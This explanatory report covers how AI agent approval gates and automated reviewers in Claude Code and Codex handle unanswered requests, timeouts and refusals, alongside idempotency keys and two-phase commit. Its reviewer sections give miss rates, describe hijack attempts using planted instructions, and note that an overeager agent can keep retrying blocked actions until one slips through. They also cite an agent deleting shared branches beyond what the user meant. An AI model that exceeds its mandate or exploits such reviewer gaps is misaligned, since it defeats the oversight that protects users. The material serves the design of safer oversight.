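# Default presumptions for unfinished and ambiguous actions in AI oversight

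## What is an unfinished agent action, and why must an overseer presume anything about it?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Organisations that use agents often want to review actions before they happen, so they build an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of these requests.

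A gate can also have a timeout, which occurs when a set waiting period ends without an answer. In the sample code of Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an agent that handles expense claims waits seven days for a decision. Developers can add a reminder to the reviewer after four hours and an alert to a manager after 24, and they can leave a request pending for months or years.

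Some actions never reach a clear end. An unfinished action leaves its overseer, the person or system responsible for checking the agent, not knowing whether the action may go ahead, whether it took effect, or whether it did harm. The overseer still has to decide what to do in the meantime and what to record.

### Three silences

Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up its old cloud storage. The agent finds a folder of 40,000 files that nobody has opened for two years and asks for permission to delete it. In a similar incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

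In the storage example, three things can be missing: the reviewer's answer, the storage service's reply, and a record that later shows what happened.

A request for approval can go unanswered before the action begins, because the reviewer has gone home or closed the window without reading it. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, distinguishes this from a refusal. Its *Elicitation* (2026) defines three possible results when a user is asked a question. "Accept" and "decline" are explicit choices, and "cancel" covers everything else, such as when the user pressed Escape, clicked outside the box, or had a browser that failed to load. It suggests, for example, offering an alternative after a decline and asking again later after a cancel.

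A lost reply occurs after the agent has sent its action. For example, a reviewer approves a deletion, the agent sends the command to delete the files, and the connection drops. In gRPC, a common framework that lets one program call another over a network, the caller and the server determine separately whether a call succeeded, and their conclusions can differ. The server may finish the job and send its answer just after the caller has stopped waiting. The caller then gets a deadline-exceeded error, which, according to gRPC's *Status Codes*, can appear even when an operation that changes the system has completed successfully. The outcome is therefore indeterminate for the agent, which cannot tell from the error whether the files are gone.

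When an agent deletes a large folder, the doubt can be about only part of the deletion. One method described in Google Cloud's *About object deletion* takes at most 1,000 files per request, so the agent would need 40 requests. If the reply to the twenty-third never arrives, 22,000 files may be known to be gone while another 1,000 are in doubt. When a person deletes the folder from Google's web console, the service accepts the request first and then deletes the files in the background, so an accepted request doesn't mean the files are already gone.

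A colleague who asks weeks later what happened to the folder may find that the logs do not settle it, or that there are no logs. AWS's *Enabling Amazon S3 server access logging* states that Amazon's S3 storage service does not collect access logs unless the customer switches them on. Even then, AWS delivers them only on a best-effort basis. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that an entry can arrive late, arrive twice or never arrive. It adds that loss and duplication are rare, but that nobody should treat the logs as a complete account of all requests.

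Even a perfect log would not settle whether an action was harmful. It could show that the agent deleted a certain file, but not whether anyone needed the file or whether the reviewer understood what "old" meant. Anthropic encountered this problem when it examined the harmful actions that its automated reviewer had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the dangerous step but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, the record included a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), but the reviewer wrongly interpreted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

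### Why waiting and blank entries are choices too

An overseer cannot avoid choosing by waiting for better information, because waiting is itself a default action, meaning what a system does while a matter is undecided. The effects of waiting depend on when it happens.

While the request to delete the folder is unanswered, the folder is kept, storage charges continue, and the task stalls. Once the agent has deleted the folder, waiting can make the loss permanent. Google's storage service has a soft delete feature that keeps deleted files recoverable for seven days by default, and Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that customers keep paying the same rate for the files during that time. The service then erases them permanently without asking anyone, as Terra, a research platform that stores its users' data on Google Cloud, warns in its help pages. Under the default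 setting, an overseer who takes more than a week to decide whether the deletion was a mistake can no longer undo it.

Even a gate without a written rule has a default in practice. In Cloudflare's basic sample, the code after the seven-day wait processes the expense without checking that an approval came back. A separate sample, on timeouts, treats an empty result as an expired wait and stops with an error. If an expired wait does return an empty result, as the check in the second sample implies, a developer who copied only the first would have an agent that processes unapproved expenses after a week without a response, even though nobody had chosen that policy.

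Records raise the same difficulty, because even an empty label in a log has a meaning. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* lists three possible statuses for each recorded operation, "Error", "Ok" and "Unset". The default is "Unset", which means that the operation completed without an error. Developers can use "Ok" to explicitly record a final judgement that the operation succeeded. Anyone who reads the log by these definitions will therefore count an operation as a success even if nobody judged it.

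Cloudflare's sample table for recording approvals has no way to record that a request timed out. Its decision column accepts only "approved" or "rejected", and another column requires the name of whoever decided. The developer can omit the request, which leaves the audit trail incomplete, or record it as a rejection and name someone as the decider even though no one decided.

### Default action and presumption

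These examples raise two questions that are easy to confuse: what the system does while a matter is undecided, and what people treat as true about the matter until evidence shows otherwise. The answer to the second question is a presumption. Courts answer the two questions separately when they hold a defendant in custody before trial but still presume that person innocent. For the folder, the answers are as follows.

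| | Default action: what happens meanwhile | Presumption: what goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered request | Keep the folder, delete it, go on waiting, or ask a second reviewer | Approved, refused, or expired without a decision |
| Lost reply | Inspect the folder, send the command again, or halt the task | Deleted, not deleted, or unknown |
| Inconclusive record | Restore the files, or let the recovery period run out | Harmful, harmless, or unresolved |

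A system can block an action without finding it unsafe. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second model that examines the agent's actions before they run, treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It would block the deletion of the branches because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone, even if nobody had shown that the branches mattered. Mass deletion of cloud storage is also on its default block list, so it would probably stop the agent in the running example whatever the folder contained, unless the user had clearly authorised deleting it.

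A system can also allow an action without judging it safe. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the reviewer. Anthropic allows this because people can inspect the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.

The distinction matters most when someone uses the record later. Anthropic's system counts refusals, and after three in a row or 20 in a session it stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. A refusal based only on unclear permission counts the same as a refusal of a plainly destructive command. That may be a sensible safeguard against an agent that persists after being refused, but an analyst who took 20 refusals as 20 attempts at harm would be reading a presumption into what were only default actions. The label "unknown" avoids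 this error when the entry is written, but anyone who later compiles statistics from the entries still has to decide how to count it.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and the two kinds of error

Engineers call the two simplest default actions at a gate "fail-closed" and "fail-open". When the check gives no answer, a fail-closed gate blocks the action, so the folder stays, while a fail-open gate lets the action go ahead, so the folder is removed.

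Security specialists generally regard failing open as a flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-636* covers products designed to fall back, after an error, to a state that is less secure than other available states. The entry's example is a network switch, a device that normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker overfills the switch's table of addresses, the switch may start sending traffic to every connected machine, including the attacker's. According to MITRE, designers accept this behaviour because they want products to "fail functional", which keeps the service running and holds down administration and support costs.

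Either default can be wrong, causing a false block that stops a harmless action or a missed harm that lets a harmful one through. Anthropic measured both errors for its two-stage automated reviewer. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, flags actions, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged ones. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful actions in a set of 52 drawn from real sessions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised missed harms to 17%. The 17% is rough because it represents about nine actions, and a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Because false blocks are a share of harmless actions and missed harms a share of harmful ones, the percentages do not show which error happens more often in daily use.

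Those rates apply when the reviewer answers. When the reviewer is silent, the default alone determines which error is possible. A fail-closed gate blocks every action that arrives during the silence, so it misses no harm among the actions it holds back but also stops all the harmless ones. A fail-open gate lets every action through, including the harmful ones.

### The 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults

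The preference for failing closed has a well-known source in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which surveys how a computer shared by many users can control who reads or changes what. Its glossary describes something like an approval gate. A "prescript" is a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement.

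The first part of the paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, sets out eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a system bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody has access until a rule grants it. They argue that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, and that lack of permission is the safer state for those objects. They add that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that excludes people tends to fail by letting someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

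The second reason is weaker for agents than it was for people at terminals. A person wrongly locked out of a computer will complain. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer route, and it usually finds one. As a result, a false block causes little disruption, but a person may never hear of it.

Under the principle, the folder clearly stays while the request is unanswered, because no one has granted permission to delete it. But Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that refusal can also do harm. They list unauthorised denial of use, in which someone prevents a legitimate user from reaching information, as one of three kinds of security violation, and they present all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates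 fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, whose safe state depends on which side of it a person is on. Outsiders cannot use it to enter, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

The principle does not resolve the case of the lost reply. The reviewer gave permission and the agent used it, so the remaining question is whether the files still exist, and a default of "no access" does not settle that. Saltzer and Schroeder come closest to an action in progress when they discuss an owner who withdraws a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. They note that letting the user finish may expose sensitive data and that cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption, but they do not choose between the two.

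Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that records could fill the gap. Some designers had proposed mechanisms that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it, like a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can break into but not without leaving damage that the owner will see. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach. Breaking into a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase the stored record of it.

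## What do agents do when nobody answers an approval request?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, generally hold back an action when its review produces no answer, then continue with whatever else they can do. The two products differ in what they tell the agent about the failed review, how many failures they allow, and when they bring in a person.

In both products, a second AI model can review requests in place of the user. A request may go unanswered because the model returns no verdict, for example when its servers are overloaded, or because the person who would otherwise decide is away.

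### Which actions Claude Code sends for review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation, new sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor generally start in this mode. Each action goes through the same steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

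1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit files in the project folder, apart from a protected set that includes the agent's own settings.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer.

An action that no rule mentions therefore waits for a decision, unless it falls under the second step. In another mode, "dontAsk", which is meant for automated pipelines, Claude Code denies every action that would otherwise have led to a prompt, so the session never waits.

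While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends allow rules that are broad enough to bypass the third step. For example, it suspends a rule that permits any command beginning with "python", because that rule would let the agent run almost any code without review.

The request to delete the 40,000 files would reach the reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because they could contain hidden hostile instructions. The reviewer therefore lacks some context. For example, it cannot tell whether the agent found the folder's name by searching or made it up.

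### What counts as permission

The reviewer treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised, so a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force-push, that detail is the branch, so "you can force-push" does not lift the block. In the storage example, the user would probably have to name the folder, not just say that the agent may delete things. An approval normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes.

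Users can also set conditions, such as asking the agent to wait for their review before it deploys new code. The block then lasts until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. The reviewer re-reads these conditions from the conversation each time, so a condition can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

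Some of the reviewer's rules give it a presumption to use when it lacks a fact about the action itself. For example, several commands in Git, a version control program, can discard edits that the user has not yet committed to the project's history. The reviewer presumes that these commands would destroy such work. Claude Code also checks for uncommitted work and shows the reviewer the result, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the presumption alone.

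A similar rule covers forced deletions where the target is a variable (a placeholder for a path) and the conversation never gives its value. The reviewer blocks the command because it cannot tell what the command would delete. The agent can clear the block by running the command again with the actual path written out.

The reviewer does the opposite when it does not know whether a code repository is public. It does not block for that reason alone, and judges the content under its other rules. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but part of the reason may be that an agent can supply a missing path in seconds, while blocking whenever a repository's visibility is unknown would stop a lot of routine work.

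### What the second stage gains and loses

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the reviewer's slower second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from about 850 to 40 in a sample of 10,000 harmless actions. But missed harms on the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage released about 19 of every 20 harmless actions that the first had flagged, and about one in nine of the harmful ones. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the organisation, missed harms rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

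Some increase in missed actions was built into the design, because the second stage checks only what the first has flagged. It can undo a correct block but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic considers the result a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

Later tests suggest that the reviewer has improved, though they measure different things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more context about the environment it was protecting. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the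 attacks to find weaknesses.

### After a refusal

A blocked agent receives an instruction to look for a safer route and a reason for the block, which in most sessions is the name of the rule that applied. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, after which the agent may try again.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves an action. A well-behaved agent can reach 20 blocks in a very long session, though at a false block rate of 0.4% this would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

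The limits no longer end a run when nobody can answer a prompt, for example when a developer starts the agent from a script and there is no window to show one. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

The new rule prevents a handful of false blocks from wasting hours of unattended work, but it also removes what Anthropic had called a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent. In a scripted run, such an agent can now keep trying, and each attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions independently each time, an agent that made four attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting one through. The actual risk is probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises a dangerous plan once will often recognise it again.

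### When the reviewer gives no verdict

A refusal at least shows that the reviewer considered the action. Anthropic also documents several failures in which it never reached a decision, and Claude Code handles them differently:

- **The reviewing model is unavailable.** It may be overloaded or the connection may have failed. The action does not run, and the agent receives a message that auto mode cannot determine whether it is safe. The agent usually tries again by itself, and it can do read-only work in the meantime.
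- **A separate safety filter refuses to process the review.** This happens because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code denies the action but tells the agent that nobody has judged it unsafe. It also tells the agent to move on, since the same conversation would set off the filter again.
- **The conversation is too long for the reviewer.** If Claude Code cannot shorten it, a user who is present gets an ordinary permission prompt. In a scripted run without another way to ask, the action does not run and the agent continues.

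In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the review as part of the agent's normal requests to its model. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action and tells the agent whether one retry could help. It sometimes adds a pause before the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's work on the current message. A scripted run ends with an error.

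As a result, an agent in a scripted run keeps working after twenty refusals, but ten consecutive responses without a verdict can end the run. This makes practical sense, because an agent can often find another route after a refusal but can do little while every review fails. As a safety measure, though, it seems backwards, because refusals are better evidence than missing verdicts that something is wrong with the agent.

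Claude Code sometimes proceeds without a review. An agent can delegate part of its task to a subagent, and the reviewer examines the subagent's work when it finishes. If the reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report but adds a note that the main agent should verify the work before relying on it. Withholding the report would not undo anything the subagent had already done.

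### When the person does not answer

Claude Code's auto mode still asks a person about a few actions. One is deleting a critical folder, such as the user's entire home folder. In the terminal, the user has two minutes to respond. If the time runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so that an unattended session can continue. A user who needs longer can press any key to stop the countdown.

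After three of these prompts expire in a session, Claude Code stops showing them and immediately denies further deletions of this kind. In effect, it presumes that the user has gone. A new message from the user resets the count.

Users can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask them before it runs a particular command, with no deadline for answering. Scripted runs normally start in manual mode, but Claude Code doesn't ask anyone for approval during them. It denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it.

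An agent that gets no answer can fall back to a default or end its turn instead of waiting indefinitely. Claude Code sometimes asks users to approve an extra charge to continue with a particular model. In earlier versions, if the user was connected from another device, it waited 60 seconds and then continued with the user's default model. Current versions can end the turn instead. The older behavior let work continue without charging users for something they had not agreed to, but it replaced the model they had chosen.

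### How Codex reviews requests

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent must request approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. Actions that the sandbox already permits run without review, so the sandbox's limits determine what happens to most actions that no rule mentions.

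The reviewer receives more information than its counterpart in Claude Code. It normally gets relevant command results and the messages the agent has shown the user, and it can make its own read-only checks. In the storage example, it could look at the search that found the folder and perhaps inspect the folder itself, although OpenAI notes that it rarely makes such checks. The extra information gives it a better basis for judging the request, but also exposes it to text that the agent or an attacker may have written.

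After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and is told not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit requires a denial rate of 20%, so occasional false blocks in a long turn will not trigger it, whereas they would eventually reach a limit based on total denials.

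A user can also override a recent denial. The override applies to one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and may deny it again if OpenAI's or the organisation's policy does not let users approve that kind of action.

Denials are rare in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

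The snapshot shows how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to estimate missed harms. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, and 99.3% of those in a set of attacks using planted instructions. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when further categories, such as destructive deletions, were included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. These figures are not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a small number of real incidents.

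Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by making 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile instructions. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. The reviewers may account for little of that gap, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even without a reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

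### How Codex came to separate timeouts from denials

OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. The first version of the reviewer did neither.

That version appears in a code change from March 2026, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, where the reviewer is called the guardian. The guardian had 90 seconds to return a risk score from 0 to 100, and Codex approved the action only if the score was below 80. If the time ran out, the code filled in a score of 100 and a risk level of "high", then denied the action. It did the same when the guardian crashed or returned an answer the code could not read.

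Blocking the action was an ordinary fail-closed default, but the score was a poor presumption because it recorded the highest possible risk for an action nobody had assessed. The agent also received the standard rejection message, which gave "unacceptable risk" as the reason and included an instruction not to seek the same result in another way. If the reviewer's servers had been slow for an hour, the average risk score for that hour would have wrongly indicated extreme danger.

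In April 2026, OpenAI changed what an agent receives when a request to run a command, access the network or use an outside tool times out. The agent now gets guidance specific to timeouts instead of the rejection message. OpenAI's documentation does not state outright what happens to the action. Because the guidance replaces a rejection, the action is most likely still blocked, with the agent left to decide whether to ask again.

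Anthropic made a similar correction in version 2.1.225 of Claude Code. Before then, when the separate safety filter refused a review, the agent got the same message as for a genuine block, and the refusal counted towards the limits of three and 20. Now the agent learns that nobody judged the action, and the refusal doesn't count towards either limit.

### How long different systems wait

Other agent software waits much longer for an answer. OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents and can use Codex to do the work, waits up to ten minutes for approval of one kind of request. If the request times out, OpenClaw returns a failed response to Codex so that the turn can continue. Cloudflare's sample expense agent, described earlier, waits a week.

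| System | Length of wait | Result if no answer comes | Further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, deleting a critical folder | Two minutes | Denies the command | Stops asking after three expired prompts |
| Claude Code, prompt required by a user's rule | No limit | Keeps the request open | None until the user answers |
| Claude Code, scripted run in manual mode | None | Denies the action unless a rule or program approves it | Agent continues |
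| Codex reviewer, March 2026 version | 90 seconds | Denies the action and records maximum risk | Agent must find a safer route or ask the user |
| OpenClaw | Ten minutes | Returns a failed response | Agent continues |
| Cloudflare's expense samples | Seven days in the basic sample | Processes the expense in the basic sample; stops with an error in the timeout sample | Developers can add a reminder after four hours and alert a manager after 24 |

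The longest time limit in the table is more than 6,000 times the shortest. This difference makes sense because a coding agent may stall mid-task until it gets an answer, whereas an expense claim can sit in a queue over a weekend. Only Cloudflare's samples include a way to reach a second person. The coding agents can ask only the user who started the session, even if that user is away.

OpenClaw's waiting periods do not keep an approval valid after the run or tool that requested it has closed. This limit is sensible because the reviewer approved the action in particular circumstances, which may change. For example, if someone approves deleting the storage folder on Friday, after the run has ended, a colleague may have put current files there by the time a new run starts on Monday.

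### Why the agent needs to know which it was

Suppose the reviewer refuses a request to delete the 40,000 files. The agent should change its plan, perhaps by listing the files for the user or moving them to cheaper storage. If it resubmits the same request, it asks the reviewer to reconsider the decision without offering anything new. Labelling the refusal "no answer" could lead the agent to resubmit the request.

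If the reviewer's servers are down, the agent has no reason to abandon the deletion. It can ask again in a few minutes, or ask the user. Labelling the outage "denied" would push the agent into a more roundabout plan, or make it give up a task the reviewer would have approved. It might also bring the agent closer to a limit meant for dangerous behaviour.

When an approval request gets no answer, the agent needs to know why before it can decide what to do next. An overloaded server may recover within seconds, so a retry makes sense. If the conversation is too long for the reviewer, retries will fail until someone shortens it, and if the account lacks access to the reviewing model, every retry will fail. Claude Code's messages therefore often include the cause of the failure as well as the fact that no verdict arrived.

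Asking again is safe after these failures because the action has not started. But if the connection breaks after the agent has issued a complete command, Claude Code does not send the original request to the model again. Anthropic explains that doing so could run the same command twice.

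## If a command times out, did it take effect?

A command that times out may never have reached the service. It may have run, with the reply lost on the network. Or it may still be running or waiting in a queue, and take effect after the agent has moved on.

These three histories look the same to the agent. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, that returned the same timeout message in each case. When two runs differed only in whether the command had taken effect, the agents' first move after the timeout matched in 87% of pairs. When both runs were of the same case, it matched in 82%, so the agents were not picking up a hidden clue.

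### Why more messages do not settle it

Asking for a confirmation, or even a confirmation of the confirmation, does not remove the doubt entirely. Computer scientists show why with the two generals problem, which the database researcher Jim Gray named in 1978. Two allied generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

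Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest exchange that does. The enemy may capture the last messenger, so the plan must work even without the last message. The generals could therefore leave that message out and have a shorter exchange that also works. This contradicts having taken the shortest one, so no exchange can guarantee a joint attack.

An agent that receives a confirmation knows that its payment went through. But no protocol can guarantee that a confirmation will get through an unreliable network, so every system needs a rule for when none arrives.

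### The cost of guessing about a $500 payment

Suppose an agent sends a $500 payment, the request times out, and experience with the service suggests a 60% chance that the payment went through. If the agent pays again without checking, its expected overpayment is 60% of $500, or $300. If it assumes the first payment succeeded, there is a 40% chance that the bill is still unpaid, so a $50 late fee would have an expected cost of $20. Checking with the service whether the payment exists costs a few cents.

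Checking first is clearly best if every payment has either finished or failed to arrive. But suppose 10 of the 60 percentage points are payments still in progress. The agent checks, finds nothing and pays again, and then the first payment completes.

| What the agent does | Never arrived (40%) | Already paid (50%) | Still in progress (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays again at once | $0 | $500 | $500 | $300 |
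| Assumes success | $50 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| Checks, and pays again if it finds nothing | $0 | $0 | $500 | $50 |

On these numbers, checking and then retrying costs more than twice as much as doing nothing. The two cost the same when payments in progress make up 4% of cases, because 4% of $500 is $20.

An agent that decides not to pay again can record the payment as unknown rather than paid, which gives someone a reason to check the account before the late fee is due.

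### Keys, queries and refunds

Repeating a command is harmless if the command is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deletion mostly works this way. In the storage example, where the reply to the twenty-third request never arrived, the agent can send the same 1,000 file names again without affecting files that are already deleted. But if a colleague has since uploaded a new file under one of the old names, the repeated command would delete it. A conditional command prevents this by deleting a file only if it is still the version the agent saw.

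A payment is not idempotent by nature, but an idempotency key can make it so:

1. The agent creates a unique key for this payment and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the key with the payment request, and the service stores the key and the payment together.
3. If no reply arrives, the agent sends the same request with the same key.
4. If the service already has the key, it returns the original result without charging again. Otherwise, it makes the payment.

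If the first request was only delayed, it arrives later with a key the service has already used, and it has no effect. The agent can keep trying until it gets an answer, so the expected overpayment is zero in all three columns of the table.

Retrying with an idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the first attempt carried the same key. Services also delete keys after a while, 24 hours in one simulated contract, and a retry after that is processed as a new payment.

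When a service does not accept keys, the usual fallback is a status query. An empty answer is inconclusive, because it may be out of date or the command may still be running. Li proves that any method that relies only on checking, and that finishes the job when the first command never arrived, can create a duplicate. To finish the job in that case, the method must at some point send the command again. If the first command is instead still in progress, everything looks the same up to that point, so the method sends the command again and creates a duplicate.

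Waiting before the check helps if someone knows the longest possible delay. When Li made every delayed command take effect after 90 seconds, 99% of tasks were completed exactly once with a 120-second wait, but only 43% with a 60-second wait. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait raised the rate only to 84%, and tasks took 50 simulated minutes on average. When software automatically attached a key to every command, 94% of tasks were completed exactly once, and tasks took a minute and a half.

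A third remedy is to repair the damage with a compensating action, such as a refund. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem extended this idea to long tasks. A saga is a series of steps, each paired with a step that undoes it. If an agent has booked a hotel and a car but cannot get a flight, it cancels the car and then the hotel.

In the payment example, paying again can become cheaper than assuming success if duplicates are cheap to refund. If getting a duplicate refunded costs $10 in fees and staff time, paying again at once has an expected cost of $6, compared with $20 for assuming success. Paying again stays cheaper until a refund costs about $33.

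That calculation holds only if somebody notices the duplicate. It also fails for actions such as sending an email, where the best compensation is a second email apologising for the first. A refund request can also time out, so it needs a key just as the payment did.

### Two-phase commit and the in-doubt state

Databases often use a stricter method, two-phase commit, when a change must happen in several places or in none. An example is a transfer that takes $500 from an account in one database and adds it to an account in another. A program known as the coordinator runs the process:

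1. The coordinator asks each database to prepare.
2. A database that can make its part of the change saves it to disk and votes yes. After that, it can no longer back out on its own.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its log and tells the databases to go ahead. If any vote is no, or fails to arrive, it aborts the transaction and the databases discard the change.
4. The databases acknowledge the decision, and the coordinator deletes its record.

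A database that has voted yes but has not received the coordinator's decision is in doubt. It cannot commit alone, because another database may have voted no, or abort alone, because the coordinator may already have sent the others a commit instruction. By default, it waits with the affected records locked, which can hold up other work for as long as the coordinator is down. An administrator can force an outcome to release the locks, but this may leave the databases inconsistent with each other.

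### Presumed abort and presumed commit

When the coordinator comes back online, an in-doubt database queries it for the transaction's outcome, but the coordinator may have no record of it. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck (1986), working on an experimental IBM database, described two protocols that define in advance what a missing record means.

Under presumed abort, if a database queries the outcome of a transaction and the coordinator has no record of it, the coordinator replies "aborted". This is safe because the coordinator writes each commit to disk before announcing it and keeps that record until every database has acknowledged the commit. A database that is still querying has not acknowledged it, so the record would still exist if the transaction had committed.

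When a transaction aborts, the coordinator can forget it immediately, without forcing a record to disk or collecting acknowledgements, because a transaction with no record is presumed aborted anyway. A database that only read data can also drop out after voting, without logging anything.

Under presumed commit, a missing record means that the transaction committed. This saves work because most transactions do commit, and the databases do not have to acknowledge a commit or force their own record of it to disk. For a commit that changes data in three databases, presumed commit needs five forced disk writes and nine messages, compared with seven writes and 12 messages under presumed abort.

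Under presumed commit, however, the coordinator must write the list of participating databases to disk before it sends any prepare requests. Otherwise, a coordinator that crashed before reaching a decision would find no record when it restarted, and would instruct an in-doubt database to commit a change that another database might have rejected. The databases must also acknowledge every abort before the coordinator can delete its record of it.

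Presumed commit suits transactions that usually succeed and change data in several places. Presumed abort suits transactions that mostly read data or often fail. The XA standard, which many commercial databases support, adopted presumed abort under the name "presumed rollback".

The rules for writing and deleting records make each presumption true, so neither is a guess about what probably happened. A missing entry in Amazon's storage access logs, however, is not enough to infer what happened, because those logs can be incomplete.

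An organisation could use this technique for its agents. The software around an agent would always save a note to disk before sending a deletion command, and keep the note until it had confirmed the result. A missing note would then mean that no deletion is outstanding, while a note without a result would mean that the deletion may or may not have taken effect. The method fails if the agent can reach the storage service by a route that doesn't save a note first.

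### What agent protocols record

Current agent protocols offer less certainty. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a program whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. The cancellation may arrive after the work is done, and the server may ignore it if the work cannot be cancelled. The program should also ignore any later reply, even though that reply might be the only proof that the command worked.

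If the connection breaks, the program cannot resume the interrupted request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July 2026 revision removed this option, so the program must send the request again under a new ID. The server cannot use the request ID to recognise the repeat, so the tool itself has to provide an idempotency key.

For longer jobs, a server can return a task ID, which the program can use to check progress even after a disconnection. This solves the lost-reply problem for every reply except the first. The server must create the task before it sends the ID, so if that message is lost, the task exists but the program cannot check on it. The latest design also dropped the command for listing tasks, so the program cannot find the ID that way.

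Agent2Agent, an open protocol that agents use to hand work to one another, has its own task states. The table compares the task states in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* with those in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference for Agent2Agent.

| Situation | Model Context Protocol | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running | "working" | "submitted" or "working" |
| Needs input | "input_required" | "input required" |
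| Finished | "completed", even if the tool returned an error | "completed" |
| Failed | "failed", for errors in the protocol itself | "failed" |
| Stopped or refused | "cancelled" | "canceled" or "rejected" |
| Unknown | No such state | "unspecified" |

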